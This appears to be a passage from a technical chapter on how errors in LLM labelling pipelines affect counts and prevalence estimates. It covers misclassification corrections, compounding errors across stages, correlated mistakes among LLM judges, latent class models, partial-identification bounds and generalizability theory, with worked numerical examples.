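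Correcting a judge model's flag count for missed problems doesn't help when the count is zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a case in the monitoring of agents that handle customer transactions. The judge caught roughly a fifth of the known problem patterns, and in one batch it raised no flags. The correction divides the number of flags by the judge's sensitivity, which still gives zero, so the corrected count can't show whether the batch held many problems or none.

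Analysts can sometimes avoid applying the correction where relevant cases are rare. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) looked for mentions of pregnancy and fetal harm in police reports of road crashes, where about one report in 1,000 was relevant. To keep false alarms from outnumbering true cases, the researchers applied the correction only to reports that a first stage had selected, 78 per cent of which were relevant. The correction works well within that group, but it cannot add back cases that the first stage missed.

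In practice, the error rates are themselves estimates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper made similar points, and measured a sensitivity of 0.871 on 70 similar pairs and a specificity of 0.968 on 94 dissimilar ones. These rates are close to those in the worked example. If the example's rates came from test sets of that size, the corrected figure of 4.7 per cent would have a 95 per cent interval from about 1 to 8.5 per cent, almost all of it due to uncertainty about the specificity. The researchers allowed for uncertainty in the error rates by resampling them when calculating intervals. They also had to assume, without testing it, that rates measured on AI-written reviews held for pairs of human reviews. Without measured error rates, an analyst can give only a range of possible values.

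### When errors cancel, add or amplify

Errors that push the total in opposite directions cancel, as the false alarms and missed cases do above, while errors in the same direction add. For example, a search that misses informal letters and a model that overlooks complaints in informal language both lower the count.

Comparisons between groups can remove part of the error. In a study of safety models for drug discovery, *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) applies the misclassification formula to two groups with the same sensitivity and specificity. The false-alarm term, 1 − specificity, is the same in both and disappears from the difference, which leaves

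apparent difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference.

With the example's label error rates, true prevalences of 10 and 5 per cent would appear as 11.7 and 7.35 per cent. The difference shrinks from 5 points to 4.35, a much smaller error than in either level. The ratio falls proportionally more, from 2 to 1.6. These results assume that the label error rates are the same for both groups. If the specificity were 0.97 for one group and 0.95 for another, and both had a true prevalence of 5 per cent, the second would appear 1.9 points higher. The formula therefore supports reporting differences rather than levels only when the groups' texts are about equally hard to label.

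Errors amplify when one mistake affects many outputs. In the worked example, a badly worded line in the prompt that lowered specificity from 0.97 to 0.95 would add 1,793 false alarms. Wrongly merging two topics moves every document filed under either. Such mistakes also make the usual confidence interval too narrow, because its formula treats documents as independent. If *n* labels have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance of the flagged share is multiplied by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. For 94,080 documents, a correlation of 0.001 multiplies the variance by 95 and the standard error by nearly 10.

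### Dependence between stages

Suppose separate tests show that each stage of a pipeline has a recall of 0.90. The pipeline's overall recall may still be higher or lower than the product of these figures.

A pipeline's recall will be higher than the product of its stages' recalls if the same cases are hard for every stage. For example, if half the cases are easy and always get through, and each stage keeps 80 per cent of the hard half, each stage tested alone has a recall of 0.90. Five such stages keep 66 per cent of the cases (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8⁵), whereas multiplying their recalls gives 59 per cent (0.9⁵). After ten stages the figures are 55 and 35 per cent. The gap arises because the early stages remove many of the hard cases, so the later stages receive an easier mix than they did in their own tests.

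The pipeline's accuracy will be lower if one stage damages the input of the next. For example, a summary that omits a qualification can mislead a labelling model that would have labelled the full text correctly. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) reports losses of up to 40 accuracy points at such handoffs between stages, and *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) found faults at two or more stages in 67 per cent of failed runs.

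Even irrelevant context can change a stage's accuracy. Liu and colleagues gave four DeepSeek models pairs of unrelated mathematics problems. The models' success rate on the second problem was 36.2 per cent when it appeared without the first, and 57.2 per cent when the prompt included an answer to the first. The instructions also differed, so the added answer may not explain the whole gain. Still, a stage's recall measured in isolation may be the wrong number to use when multiplying recalls across stages. It is safer to run the full pipeline and measure each stage on the input it receives there.

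### When a later stage can repair a mistake

A later stage can correct an earlier stage's errors only if it has the information to do so. A second model that rereads only the flagged documents can remove false alarms, but it cannot recover the 441 cases in the example that the first model left unflagged, the 90 for which the first model returned nothing, or the 500 that never entered the collection.

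The second model also needs the source text. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the first step of arithmetic pipelines and found that later steps recovered far better when given the original problem. Two of the four models changed nothing when asked to inspect work without the original problem. In a document pipeline, a checker given only the extracted record can detect an impossible date but not a plausible wrong one.

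Checking can do harm as well. Let *e* be the error rate before the check, *d* the share of errors the checker corrects, and *w* the share of correct outputs it spoils. Afterwards the error rate is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

If 5 per cent of labels are wrong, and a checker corrects 60 per cent of the wrong labels but spoils 4 per cent of the correct ones, the error rate rises to 5.8 per cent. When most labels are already correct, a checker reduces the error rate only if it very rarely spoils a correct label.

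Many pipelines instead reject an output that fails a check and ask the model to try again. Liu and colleagues show what this achieves. Let ρ now be the chance that the check rejects an attempt, α the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, and *R* the number of attempts allowed. The step fails with probability

ρ^R + (1 − ρ^R)α.

The first term is the chance that every attempt fails the check. More attempts shrink it quickly but do not change α. The literature-review pipeline described earlier checked formatting. More attempts at such a check reduce nonresponse, but a wrong value in a well-formed record will pass every time.

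### Must accuracy decay exponentially?

The series product underlies a popular argument that long AI processes are bound to fail. In a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) applied it to the tokens, or pieces of words, that a language model generates in sequence. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. On his slide, he called this unfixable without a major redesign. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) makes the same calculation for workflows. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, 90.4 per cent of ten-step workflows succeed, but only 36.6 per cent of 100-step workflows do.

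The arithmetic is right, given three assumptions that Miranda (2026) identifies in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the system never recovers from an error. LeCun's slides for a September 2025 seminar included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

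Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether the error rate is constant. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of the Qwen and Gemma models they compared made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, they rewrote the earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes. More mistakes in the earlier turns led to more mistakes later, so the exponential formula was too optimistic for these models. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering, and GPT-5, a leading model at the time, completed more than 2,100 steps.

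In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew an earlier hypothesis that AI agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human working time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) had found that a constant rate explained agents' success on research-engineering tasks of different lengths, but an analysis by Gus Hamilton later fitted a more flexible curve. If an agent succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks, a constant failure rate predicts 6 per cent success on four-hour tasks and 93 per cent on six-minute tasks. The newer curve, with its typical shape value of 0.6, predicts 20 per cent and 84 per cent.

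Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such a curve cannot show whether the risk of failure falls during a task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, produces the same shape, for the same reason that the mixture of easy and hard cases above kept more than the simple product predicts. In all four of Zhao's experiments on two open models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Success may therefore fall more slowly than exponentially across a set of tasks even if each step gets harder as a task gets longer.

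A further objection is that errors cluster at a few difficult points, as *LEAD* (2026) reports for long puzzles, but clustering alone does not make long outputs reliable. A 1,000-token answer has almost no chance of being perfect if every token has a 1 per cent chance of error, or if 90 of the tokens have an 11 per cent chance and the rest have none. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) derives a slower decline in accuracy by assuming that the number of critical tokens grows more slowly than the text. The paper presents this account as a synthesis of other findings and does not measure all its parts together.

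Recovery makes the biggest difference. Suppose that at each step a correct process goes wrong with probability *e* and a wrong one recovers with probability *c*. Over many steps, the chance that the process is correct settles at *c*/(*e* + *c*). With *e* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.09, that is 90 per cent, whether the process has 100 steps or a million.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, prevented errors from being carried forward in the first place. They had a model solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks and 1,048,575 moves. For each move they sampled answers until one led by *k* votes. If a single answer is right with probability *q* and all wrong answers agree with one another, the vote picks the right one with probability

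1 / [1 + ((1 − *q*)/*q*)ᵏ].

If each answer has a 99 per cent chance of being correct, requiring a lead of three votes gives a 34 per cent chance of finishing without a mistake, and requiring a lead of four gives a 99 per cent chance. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes from a model that was wrong about once in 1,000 moves, and the system made every move correctly.

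Accuracy therefore does not have to decay exponentially. But voting worked because the errors were mostly unrelated. In two runs over the same 10,000 moves, the model got no move wrong in both. Voting cannot correct a misunderstanding that the model repeats in every run.

The exponential argument also concerns a quantity that a document pipeline does not report, the chance that a whole chain contains no mistake. A pipeline may process 94,080 documents, but each goes through only a handful of stages, and a mistake on one document need not affect the next. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, a run with no mistakes is practically impossible, but about 94 wrong labels could move the total by at most 0.1 percentage points.

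### How confidence signals lose their meaning

A model's answer often comes with a signal of its reliability, such as the probability the model assigned to it or the share of repeated runs that agreed. These signals could help an overseer estimate the error of the total if they reached the end of the pipeline intact. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys what happens to them on the way. Its main point is that a number can pass unchanged from one component to another while the meaning people or programs give it changes.

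They describe three ways this can go wrong. In semantic drift, a signal loses its original meaning. If four out of five runs agree on a label, a program may store 0.8 in a column called "confidence", and an analyst may later read it as an 80 per cent chance that the label is correct. In object drift, people treat a signal about one thing as a signal about another. Anyone who cited the Digital Fairness Act pipeline's rate of matched quotations as the accuracy of its topic counts would make this mistake. In role mismatch, people use a signal for a purpose it is too weak to support, for example when they take a score meant for choosing which documents to check first and use it as the cut-off for which ones to count.

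Information about uncertainty can also be lost between stages. Suppose a model assigns each of 1,000 documents a 30 per cent chance of being a case, and these probabilities are accurate on average, so about 300 documents are cases. A program that counts only documents above 50 per cent will report none, and its output will not show the uncertainty. Xia and colleagues observe that single scores pass easily between components but carry little information about what they cover. Intervals and structured reports preserve more, but the receiving component often cannot use them.

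A pipeline may detect a problem but fail to recover from it. This happened in 71 of 240 sequences when *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) deliberately degraded the evidence given to a multi-stage pipeline.

Xia and colleagues found no general rules for combining signals from different components into one that remains accurate. Multiplying the confidence scores of successive stages does not provide such a rule. Like the product of separately measured recalls, the product of these scores would be correct only if each score gave the chance of success on the inputs that stage actually received, given that the earlier stages had succeeded.

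## Theory: what can be inferred when no output has been checked

The Rogan-Gladen correction requires a model's sensitivity and specificity, which people normally measure by checking some of its outputs. An overseer who has checked none can still run several models on the same documents, or one model several times, and see where the answers agree. Statisticians can estimate error rates from agreement alone, but only under an assumption that language models often violate. Without that assumption, the outputs put no limits on the true total.

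### Estimating error rates from agreement

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses mistakes in patient records. Its method estimates each observer's error rates even when nobody knows the true answers.

A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose three models label the same documents, each model is equally accurate on cases and non-cases, and the models make mistakes independently of one another. Models 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *q*₁ and *q*₂, they agree on a share of documents

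*A*₁₂ = *q*₁*q*₂ + (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂),

which rearranges to 2*A*₁₂ − 1 = (2*q*₁ − 1)(2*q*₂ − 1). The three pairs of models give three such equations for three unknown accuracies, and solving them gives

(2*q*₁ − 1)² = (2*A*₁₂ − 1)(2*A*₁₃ − 1) / (2*A*₂₃ − 1).

If models 1 and 2 agree on 82 per cent of documents, and each agrees with model 3 on 74 per cent, then models 1 and 2 are 90 per cent accurate and model 3 is 80 per cent accurate. Accuracies of 10, 10 and 20 per cent would produce the same agreement rates, so the analyst also has to assume that the models do better than chance.

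The full method allows a model to have different error rates on cases and non-cases. With three models and yes-or-no labels, there are seven unknowns: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities. The data also supply seven facts, because there are eight possible patterns of answers and their shares must add up to 100 per cent. Two models would supply only three facts for five unknowns (Spencer, 2008, *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*). To estimate the unknowns, a program starts with provisional labels, such as the majority vote, and calculates each model's error rates as if those labels were right. It then uses the error rates to revise the probability of each label, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

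The method needs conditional independence. Among documents with the same true label, a mistake by one model must not make a mistake by another any more or less likely. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, write this as

P(*J*₁, …, *J*ₖ | *Y*) = P(*J*₁ | *Y*) × … × P(*J*ₖ | *Y*),

where *Y* is the true label and the *J*s are the models' answers.

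An extreme case shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose models 1 and 2 are copies of each other and all three models are 80 per cent accurate. The copies always agree, and each agrees with model 3 on 68 per cent of documents. The formula then gives an accuracy of 100 per cent for the copies and 68 per cent for model 3, because it treats the copies' shared mistakes as correct answers.

### Experience in medicine and surveys

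Methods of this kind are called latent class models because they treat each item's true class as latent, or unobserved. Researchers have used them for decades to evaluate medical tests and survey questions, and have sometimes been able to compare the results with the truth. Spencer describes two such comparisons.

In one study, 666 people took three tests for hearing impairment. The latent class model estimated the first test's false positive rate at 12.9 per cent, but a more reliable examination put it at 40.1 per cent. The model also overestimated the share of people with impaired hearing, estimating 54 per cent instead of 42.

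In the other, a survey asked 954 University of Maryland graduates in three ways whether they had ever received a failing or near-failing grade. University records showed that between 25 and 59 per cent of those who had received one did not report it, depending on the wording. For the two wordings with the lowest rates, 25.0 and 26.2 per cent, the latent class model estimated 1.2 and 2.1 per cent. Many people who concealed a bad grade probably did so every time, so their answers matched those of people who had never received one.

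Spencer explains this with Uebersax's 1988 result. Under fairly general conditions, fitting a latent class model in effect defines the classes so that the error rates are as small as possible, which tends to make the tests look more accurate than they are.

*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that medical tests can make the same mistakes if they measure the same biomarker, or if mild cases are hard for all of them to detect. The basic latent class model assumes that tests err independently. With three yes-or-no tests, it has seven parameters to fit to seven independent proportions, so it will usually fit perfectly even if that assumption is false. In *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues found that statistical tests of fit can have trouble detecting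 the violation.

Even so, a flawed latent class model may be better than none. Simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* confirmed earlier findings that wrongly assuming independence is much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. An analyst who publishes the uncorrected share of items that a model flagged is doing the latter.

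### Why language models share mistakes

Balasubramanian and colleagues give several reasons to expect dependence between language models. Developers train them on much of the same text and build them in similar ways, and analysts often give them all the same prompt.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strong the dependence is. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as the truth. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. If *k* models have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth

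*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ]

independent models, which here gives 2.18. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

All nine models mislabelled the same 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such pairs would have been less than one. Unanimous labels were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent under independence. An overseer who assumed independence and accepted unanimous labels without checking them would therefore have let through hundreds of times more errors than they expected.

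Choosing models from different developers hardly helped. The correlation between two models' errors was about 0.44 when they came from the same developer and 0.39 when they came from different ones. The sentence pairs were often ambiguous, which could explain some of the shared errors, but the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones on pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and Kohli acknowledges that the errors of later models may be less correlated.

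Dawid and Skene's method did not overcome the problem. On these pairs it was 70.7 per cent accurate, compared with 72.0 per cent for a simple majority vote, although it did slightly better than the vote on another set. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for three models that judged whether passages from company accounts complied with accounting standards. The method and a majority vote both had an F1 of 0.671, while Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 0.713. One of the other models, GPT-4.1, answered "not complied" for 95.5 per cent of the passages, compared with 15.8 per cent for human analysts. The test was severe because it included only passages on which the three models disagreed.

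An analyst can instead try to model the dependence. Balasubramanian and colleagues use an Ising model, which has a term for how strongly each pair of LLMs tends to answer alike. They fitted it without true labels and tested it with six LLMs on three tasks. Compared with a weighted majority vote, it raised accuracy from 82 to 90 per cent for judging whether a text answered a question, from 72 to 79 for toxic comments and from 61 to 68 for summaries. These gains suggest that a method that uses the pattern of agreement can recover some of the accuracy lost to correlated errors, although Kohli had concluded that no way of weighting the votes could make up for them. The Ising model still assumes a particular form of dependence, which the analyst cannot confirm without true labels.

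### Asking one model many times

Running one model repeatedly costs less than running a panel of models, but the errors are even more alike. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct. Each model judged 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 judgments. On the part of the benchmark where half the answers were correct, ten repeated judgments gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

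The usual latent class model for repeated judgments assumes that they are independent, with one probability of "yes" for correct answers and another for incorrect ones. For each kind of answer, the number of "yes" judgments out of ten then follows a binomial distribution. Zhang and Martinez fitted this model in 42 settings, one for each combination of LLM, prompt and part of the benchmark. The LLMs usually gave the same judgment all ten times, whether it was right or wrong. Independent judgments would be unanimous this often only if errors were very rare, so the method greatly underestimated the error rates. Its 95 per cent intervals for the false positive rate missed the true value in all 42 settings.

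Their alternative, the beta-binomial model, in effect gives each item its own coin. If *p* is the prevalence, the number of "yes" judgments out of *N* follows

(1 − *p*) × BetaBin(*N*, ε₀*s*, (1 − ε₀)*s*) + *p* × BetaBin(*N*, (1 − ε₁)*s*, ε₁*s*), with *s* = (1 − ρ)/ρ.

Here ε₀ is the false positive rate, ε₁ is the share of true cases that the model misses, and ρ is the correlation between two judgments of the same item. When ρ is zero, the formula reduces to the binomial version. Zhang and Martinez prove that an analyst who does not know ρ needs at least five judgments per item to estimate all the quantities in almost every case. If ρ is 1, repeated judgments are identical, so no number of them is enough.

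| | Binomial | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|
| Interval hit rate for prevalence, balanced items | 62% | 90% |
| Interval hit rate for prevalence, harder items | 52% | 90% |
| Interval hit rate for false positive rate, balanced items | 0% | 90% |
| Interval hit rate for false positive rate, harder items | 0% | 57% |
| Average width of the interval for false positive rate, balanced items | 4 points | 53 points |

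The new model is clearly better, but much of the improvement comes from accounting for how little we can infer from the judgments. With an interval 53 points wide, the false positive rate is still very uncertain.

The results also depended heavily on sensitivity + specificity − 1, the divisor in the Rogan-Gladen correction. The estimated prevalence was off by an average of 2.7 percentage points when this divisor was above 0.8, and by 33.5 points when it was below 0.2. In seven settings it was zero or negative, meaning the model accepted incorrect answers at least as often as correct ones. The judgments alone cannot reveal this, because a model that is usually wrong produces the same counts as one that is usually right would if the cases and non-cases were swapped. Zhang and Martinez therefore advise checking a small sample before relying on the method.

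In their simulations, the beta-binomial model's 95 per cent intervals contained the true prevalence only 69 per cent of the time when the correlation was 0.75, and only 44 per cent of the time when it was 0.90. The simulations calculated intervals differently from the main study, so the figures are not directly comparable. But under the benchmark's standard prompt, six of the seven real models had correlations above 0.7 on the balanced items.

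### What remains without independence

In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in a few lines that, without assumptions about how the models' errors depend on one another, the outputs provide no information about prevalence.

Let *v* be a pattern of answers to one document, such as "yes" from two models and "no" from a third. The share of documents with this pattern, P(*v*), combines its share among non-cases, P₀(*v*), with its share among cases, P₁(*v*):

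P(*v*) = (1 − *p*)P₀(*v*) + *p*P₁(*v*).

The overseer can observe only P(*v*). Suppose the answers are unrelated to the truth, so that P₀(*v*) and P₁(*v*) both equal P(*v*). The right-hand side is then (1 − *p*)P(*v*) + *p*P(*v*), which equals P(*v*) for every value of *p*. Therefore, the same outputs are compatible with any prevalence from 0 to 100 per cent, however many documents, models or runs there are.

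Dawid and Skene's method avoids this conclusion only by assuming that the models err independently. Under that assumption, models whose answers were unrelated to the truth would agree no more often than by chance, so the method takes more frequent agreement to mean that their answers depend on the truth. If errors can depend on one another, a shared bias explains the agreement just as well.

Chen and colleagues add milder assumptions, since it may seem unreasonable to allow for models whose answers have nothing to do with the truth. One is that true cases receive at least as many "yes" answers on average as non-cases. These assumptions don't narrow the range, because they still allow the two averages to be equal. Requiring a strictly higher average for true cases would not help either, since the difference could be tiny.

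The result also limits confidence intervals. Chen and colleagues prove that if a method always gives an interval, and the interval contains the true value at least 95 per cent of the time whatever the dependence, the method must return the whole range from 0 to 100 per cent at least 90 per cent of the time.

### Bounds from outside knowledge

The range narrows once the overseer knows something about a model's accuracy from another source, such as a sample that people have checked. Knowing that sensitivity is at least *a* and specificity is at least *b* is enough, even without exact error rates.

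Let *w* be the share of documents that the model flags, known as the apparent prevalence in the Rogan-Gladen correction. It consists of correct flags and false alarms.

The upper bound comes from the case with no false alarms, where the flagged share is sensitivity × *p*. False alarms can only add to that share, so *w* is at least *ap* and *p* is at most *w*/*a*.

For the lower bound, suppose the model finds every case and raises as many false alarms as *b* allows. The flagged share cannot exceed *p* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*), which equals 1 − *b* + *bp*. Rearranging gives

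(*w* + *b* − 1)/*b* ≤ *p* ≤ *w*/*a*.

A negative lower bound becomes 0, and an upper bound above 1 becomes 1. The derivation uses only the total number of flags, so it does not assume that errors are independent. Either bound could be the true value, so narrowing the range requires more data or another assumption.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the bounds with 1,000 chatbot responses, 65 per cent of which experts had judged toxic. Three models, all now old, labelled the same responses.

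| | Flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Range for the toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.2% | 0.795 | 0.871 | 49.7–70.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.3% | 0.662 | 0.849 | 39.1–73.0% |
| Claude-2 | 27.2% | 0.345 | 0.863 | 15.6–78.9% |
| Vote counts only | 43.9% on average | 0.601 on average | 0.861 on average | 34.8–73.1% |

The true share must be between 49.7 and 70.7 per cent, the range where all three models' ranges overlap. Both limits come from GPT-4, so the two less accurate models did not narrow the range. Allowing for uncertainty in the measured sensitivities and specificities widens the range to between 46.8 and 74.4 per cent.

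If the analyst has stored only the number of models that flagged each response, the range is nearly twice as wide. Two votes could come from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, as they did for 25 per cent of responses, or from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, as they did for 1 per cent. The analyst can't distinguish these cases from a vote count, and so has to use the models' average accuracy, which Claude-2 lowers. For a further 28,194 responses, only the counts were available, and the bounds ran from 55.4 to 100 per cent. Storing each model's answer under its name would have avoided this loss with almost no extra work.

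When one model answers several times, the number of "yes" answers for each document can also narrow the bounds on prevalence. In a simulation with five answers per document and a true prevalence of 65 per cent, the average answer alone gave bounds of 38 and 81 per cent. A prevalence of 81 per cent would have required the other 19 per cent of documents to receive no "yes" answers, but only 12 per cent received none. Using all the counts narrowed the bounds to 48 and 78 per cent.

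### Bounds for the 100,000-document example

In the earlier example of 100,000 documents, the model labelled 94,080 and flagged 7.08 per cent of them. Suppose the overseer knows only that its sensitivity is at least 0.85 and its specificity at least 0.96. The bounds are

(0.0708 + 0.96 − 1)/0.96 = 3.2 per cent and 0.0708/0.85 = 8.3 per cent,

or about 3,017 to 7,834 cases among the documents that the model labelled. The true number is 4,410.

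The other 5,920 documents never entered the collection or received no answer. Chen and colleagues' bounds don't apply to them because they have no labels. The economist Charles Manski's worst-case bounds deal with missing data by considering both extremes. The total could be as low as 3,017 if none of the missing documents are cases, and as high as 7,834 + 5,920 = 13,754 if all of them are. The range for the whole collection is therefore about 3.0 to 13.8 per cent.

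In general, if a share *m* of the documents is missing and the bounds for the rest are *L* and *U*, the range runs from (1 − *m*)*L* to (1 − *m*)*U* + *m*. Even a few missing documents can therefore cause a lot of uncertainty. Here they are 5.9 per cent of the collection but account for 5.9 of the range's 10.7 percentage points, more than the labelling errors do.

### Wide ranges or stronger assumptions

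Whether such bounds are too wide to use depends on the decision. If the range is 3.0 to 13.8 per cent, an agency that will act when more than 2 per cent of submissions raise a complaint can act, but an agency with a threshold of 10 per cent cannot tell whether the true share exceeds it. The analyst can get a narrower range from the same outputs only by assuming more.

| What the analyst assumes | Share of all documents that are cases |
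|---|---|
| Nothing about accuracy or the missing documents | 0–100% |
| Sensitivity at least 0.85 and specificity at least 0.96 | 3.0–13.8% |
| Also, at most a quarter of the missing documents are cases | 3.0–9.3% |
| Also, cases are as common among the missing documents as among the rest | 3.2–8.3% |
| Also, sensitivity is exactly 0.90 and specificity exactly 0.97 | 4.7% |

The most precise answer is the Rogan-Gladen figure from the earlier example, which is below the true 5 per cent because cases are more common among the missing documents. The error is small here, but an analyst could not detect it from the outputs, and the hearing tests and repeated judgments show that an untested assumption can cause much larger errors. An analyst who prefers the precise figure should at least publish the wide range beside it and state the extra assumption that the precise figure requires.

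However, the wide range also rests on assumptions. If the overseer could be sure only that specificity was at least 0.93, the lower bound for the labelled documents would fall from 3.2 to 0.1 per cent, because false alarms could account for nearly all the flags. When cases are rare, the lower bound is only as trustworthy as the evidence on specificity, and a figure measured on one collection may not hold for another. Using several named models provides a partial check, because if their ranges do not overlap, at least one of the assumed accuracies must be wrong. A single model's flagged share cannot reveal such an error, because the range always includes that share.

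The bounds also show which further work would be useful. Of the 5,920 missing documents, the model received 1,920 but returned no answer. If a rerun succeeded and the model flagged the same share of these as of the labelled documents, the range would narrow to between 3.1 and 12.0 per cent. Running more models on the 94,080 documents that already have labels would not reduce the uncertainty about the missing ones. It would narrow the range for the labelled documents only if the overseer knew something about the new models' accuracy.

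## Experiments that vary the model, the prompt and the settings

An analyst runs a pipeline with one model, one prompt and one temperature, but could usually have justified several others. Rerunning the same documents with these alternatives shows how much the final figure depends on the analyst's choices. The analyst cannot tell how accurate the models are from their agreement alone, without further knowledge or assumptions.

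### The crossed design

In a crossed design, the researcher processes every item under every combination of choices. With 30 documents, three prompt wordings, three models, three temperatures and five repeats, this takes 30 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 4,050 calls. All the models receive the same documents, so a difference between their averages cannot be due to one model getting harder documents.

The researcher then divides the variance of the results among the factors and their interactions. If one model flags 3 percentage points more documents than another under every prompt, the researcher attributes the difference to the model. Two models may also flag the same number of documents but not the same ones, which counts as an interaction between item and model. Over a large collection, disagreements about individual items mostly average out, but an overall difference between models does not.

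Psychologists developed this method, called generalizability theory, for tests that people mark, and Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on applying the theory to LLM ratings, describes it as a way to examine whether a score would have been much the same under other conditions that the researcher would have accepted just as readily. A first experiment, the G-study, estimates how much variance each factor contributes. A decision study, or D-study, uses those estimates to predict how precise other designs would be. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) reports both kinds of study for human and AI markers of essays.

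Repeating a run without changing anything is a poor substitute because, as the tutorial points out, it covers only the prompt and model that the analyst happened to use. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge model scored 20 responses twice and gave identical scores, so its reliability was a perfect 1.000. A very bad judge could also give identical scores twice, so the researchers varied the phrasing of the prompt. In their simulation of a judge that never changes its answer to a given phrasing, using three phrasings lowered the estimated reliability to 0.865.

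Generalizability theory also separates errors that change the order of items from errors that move all scores up or down. Only the first kind matters for ranking essays, but both affect a published share or count, so high reliability for rankings is not evidence that the share or count is stable.

### Total evaluation error

Solomon Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* builds its framework, total evaluation error, on this theory. It models each score as a sum:

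score = overall mean + item + prompt + temperature + judge
+ (item × prompt) + (item × temperature) + (prompt × temperature) + (item × judge) + (prompt × judge)
+ cell + repeat.

Each term after the mean is a departure from it. The "item × judge" term, for example, is how unusually strict one judge is about one particular item. "Cell" is the effect specific to one combination of item, prompt, temperature and judge, and "repeat" is the variation between calls with identical inputs. The model assumes that the random effects are independent and that all the prompt wordings measure the same thing.

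Now suppose an analyst plans to use *N* items, *V* prompt wordings, *M* judges and *R* repeats at one temperature. Writing σ² for the variance of each effect, the variance of the average score is

[σ²(item) + σ²(item × temperature)] / *N*
+ [σ²(prompt) + σ²(prompt × temperature)] / *V*
+ σ²(judge) / *M*
+ σ²(item × prompt) / *NV* + σ²(item × judge) / *NM* + σ²(prompt × judge) / *VM*
+ σ²(cell) / *NVM* + σ²(repeat) / *NVMR*.

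The divisor of each term is the number of separate draws of that effect in the design. An analyst who uses one prompt on a million documents has a million draws of the item effect but still only one of the prompt effect. As *N* grows, every term with *N* in its divisor shrinks towards zero, and what remains is

[σ²(prompt) + σ²(prompt × temperature)] / *V* + σ²(judge) / *M* + σ²(prompt × judge) / *VM*.

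The usual standard error takes account only of *N*, so it shrinks towards zero while the real uncertainty does not.

In an invented example, a pipeline flags about one document in ten, so single labels have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The share flagged varies with a standard deviation of 3 points across the judges that the analyst might have chosen, and 2 points across the prompts. The other effects are zero.

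| Documents | Usual standard error (points) | Actual standard error, one prompt and one judge | Interval hit rate | Actual standard error, three prompts and three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 79% | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 38% | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 13% | 2.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 4% | 2.1 |

The hit rate falls for the same reason it did for the model with a 4-point bias. The chosen judge and prompt push every document's result in the same direction, so within a single run their effect is a bias. The analyst sees it as variance only by trying other judges and prompts. Even then, the average over all acceptable configurations, which is the target in this table, may be wrong.

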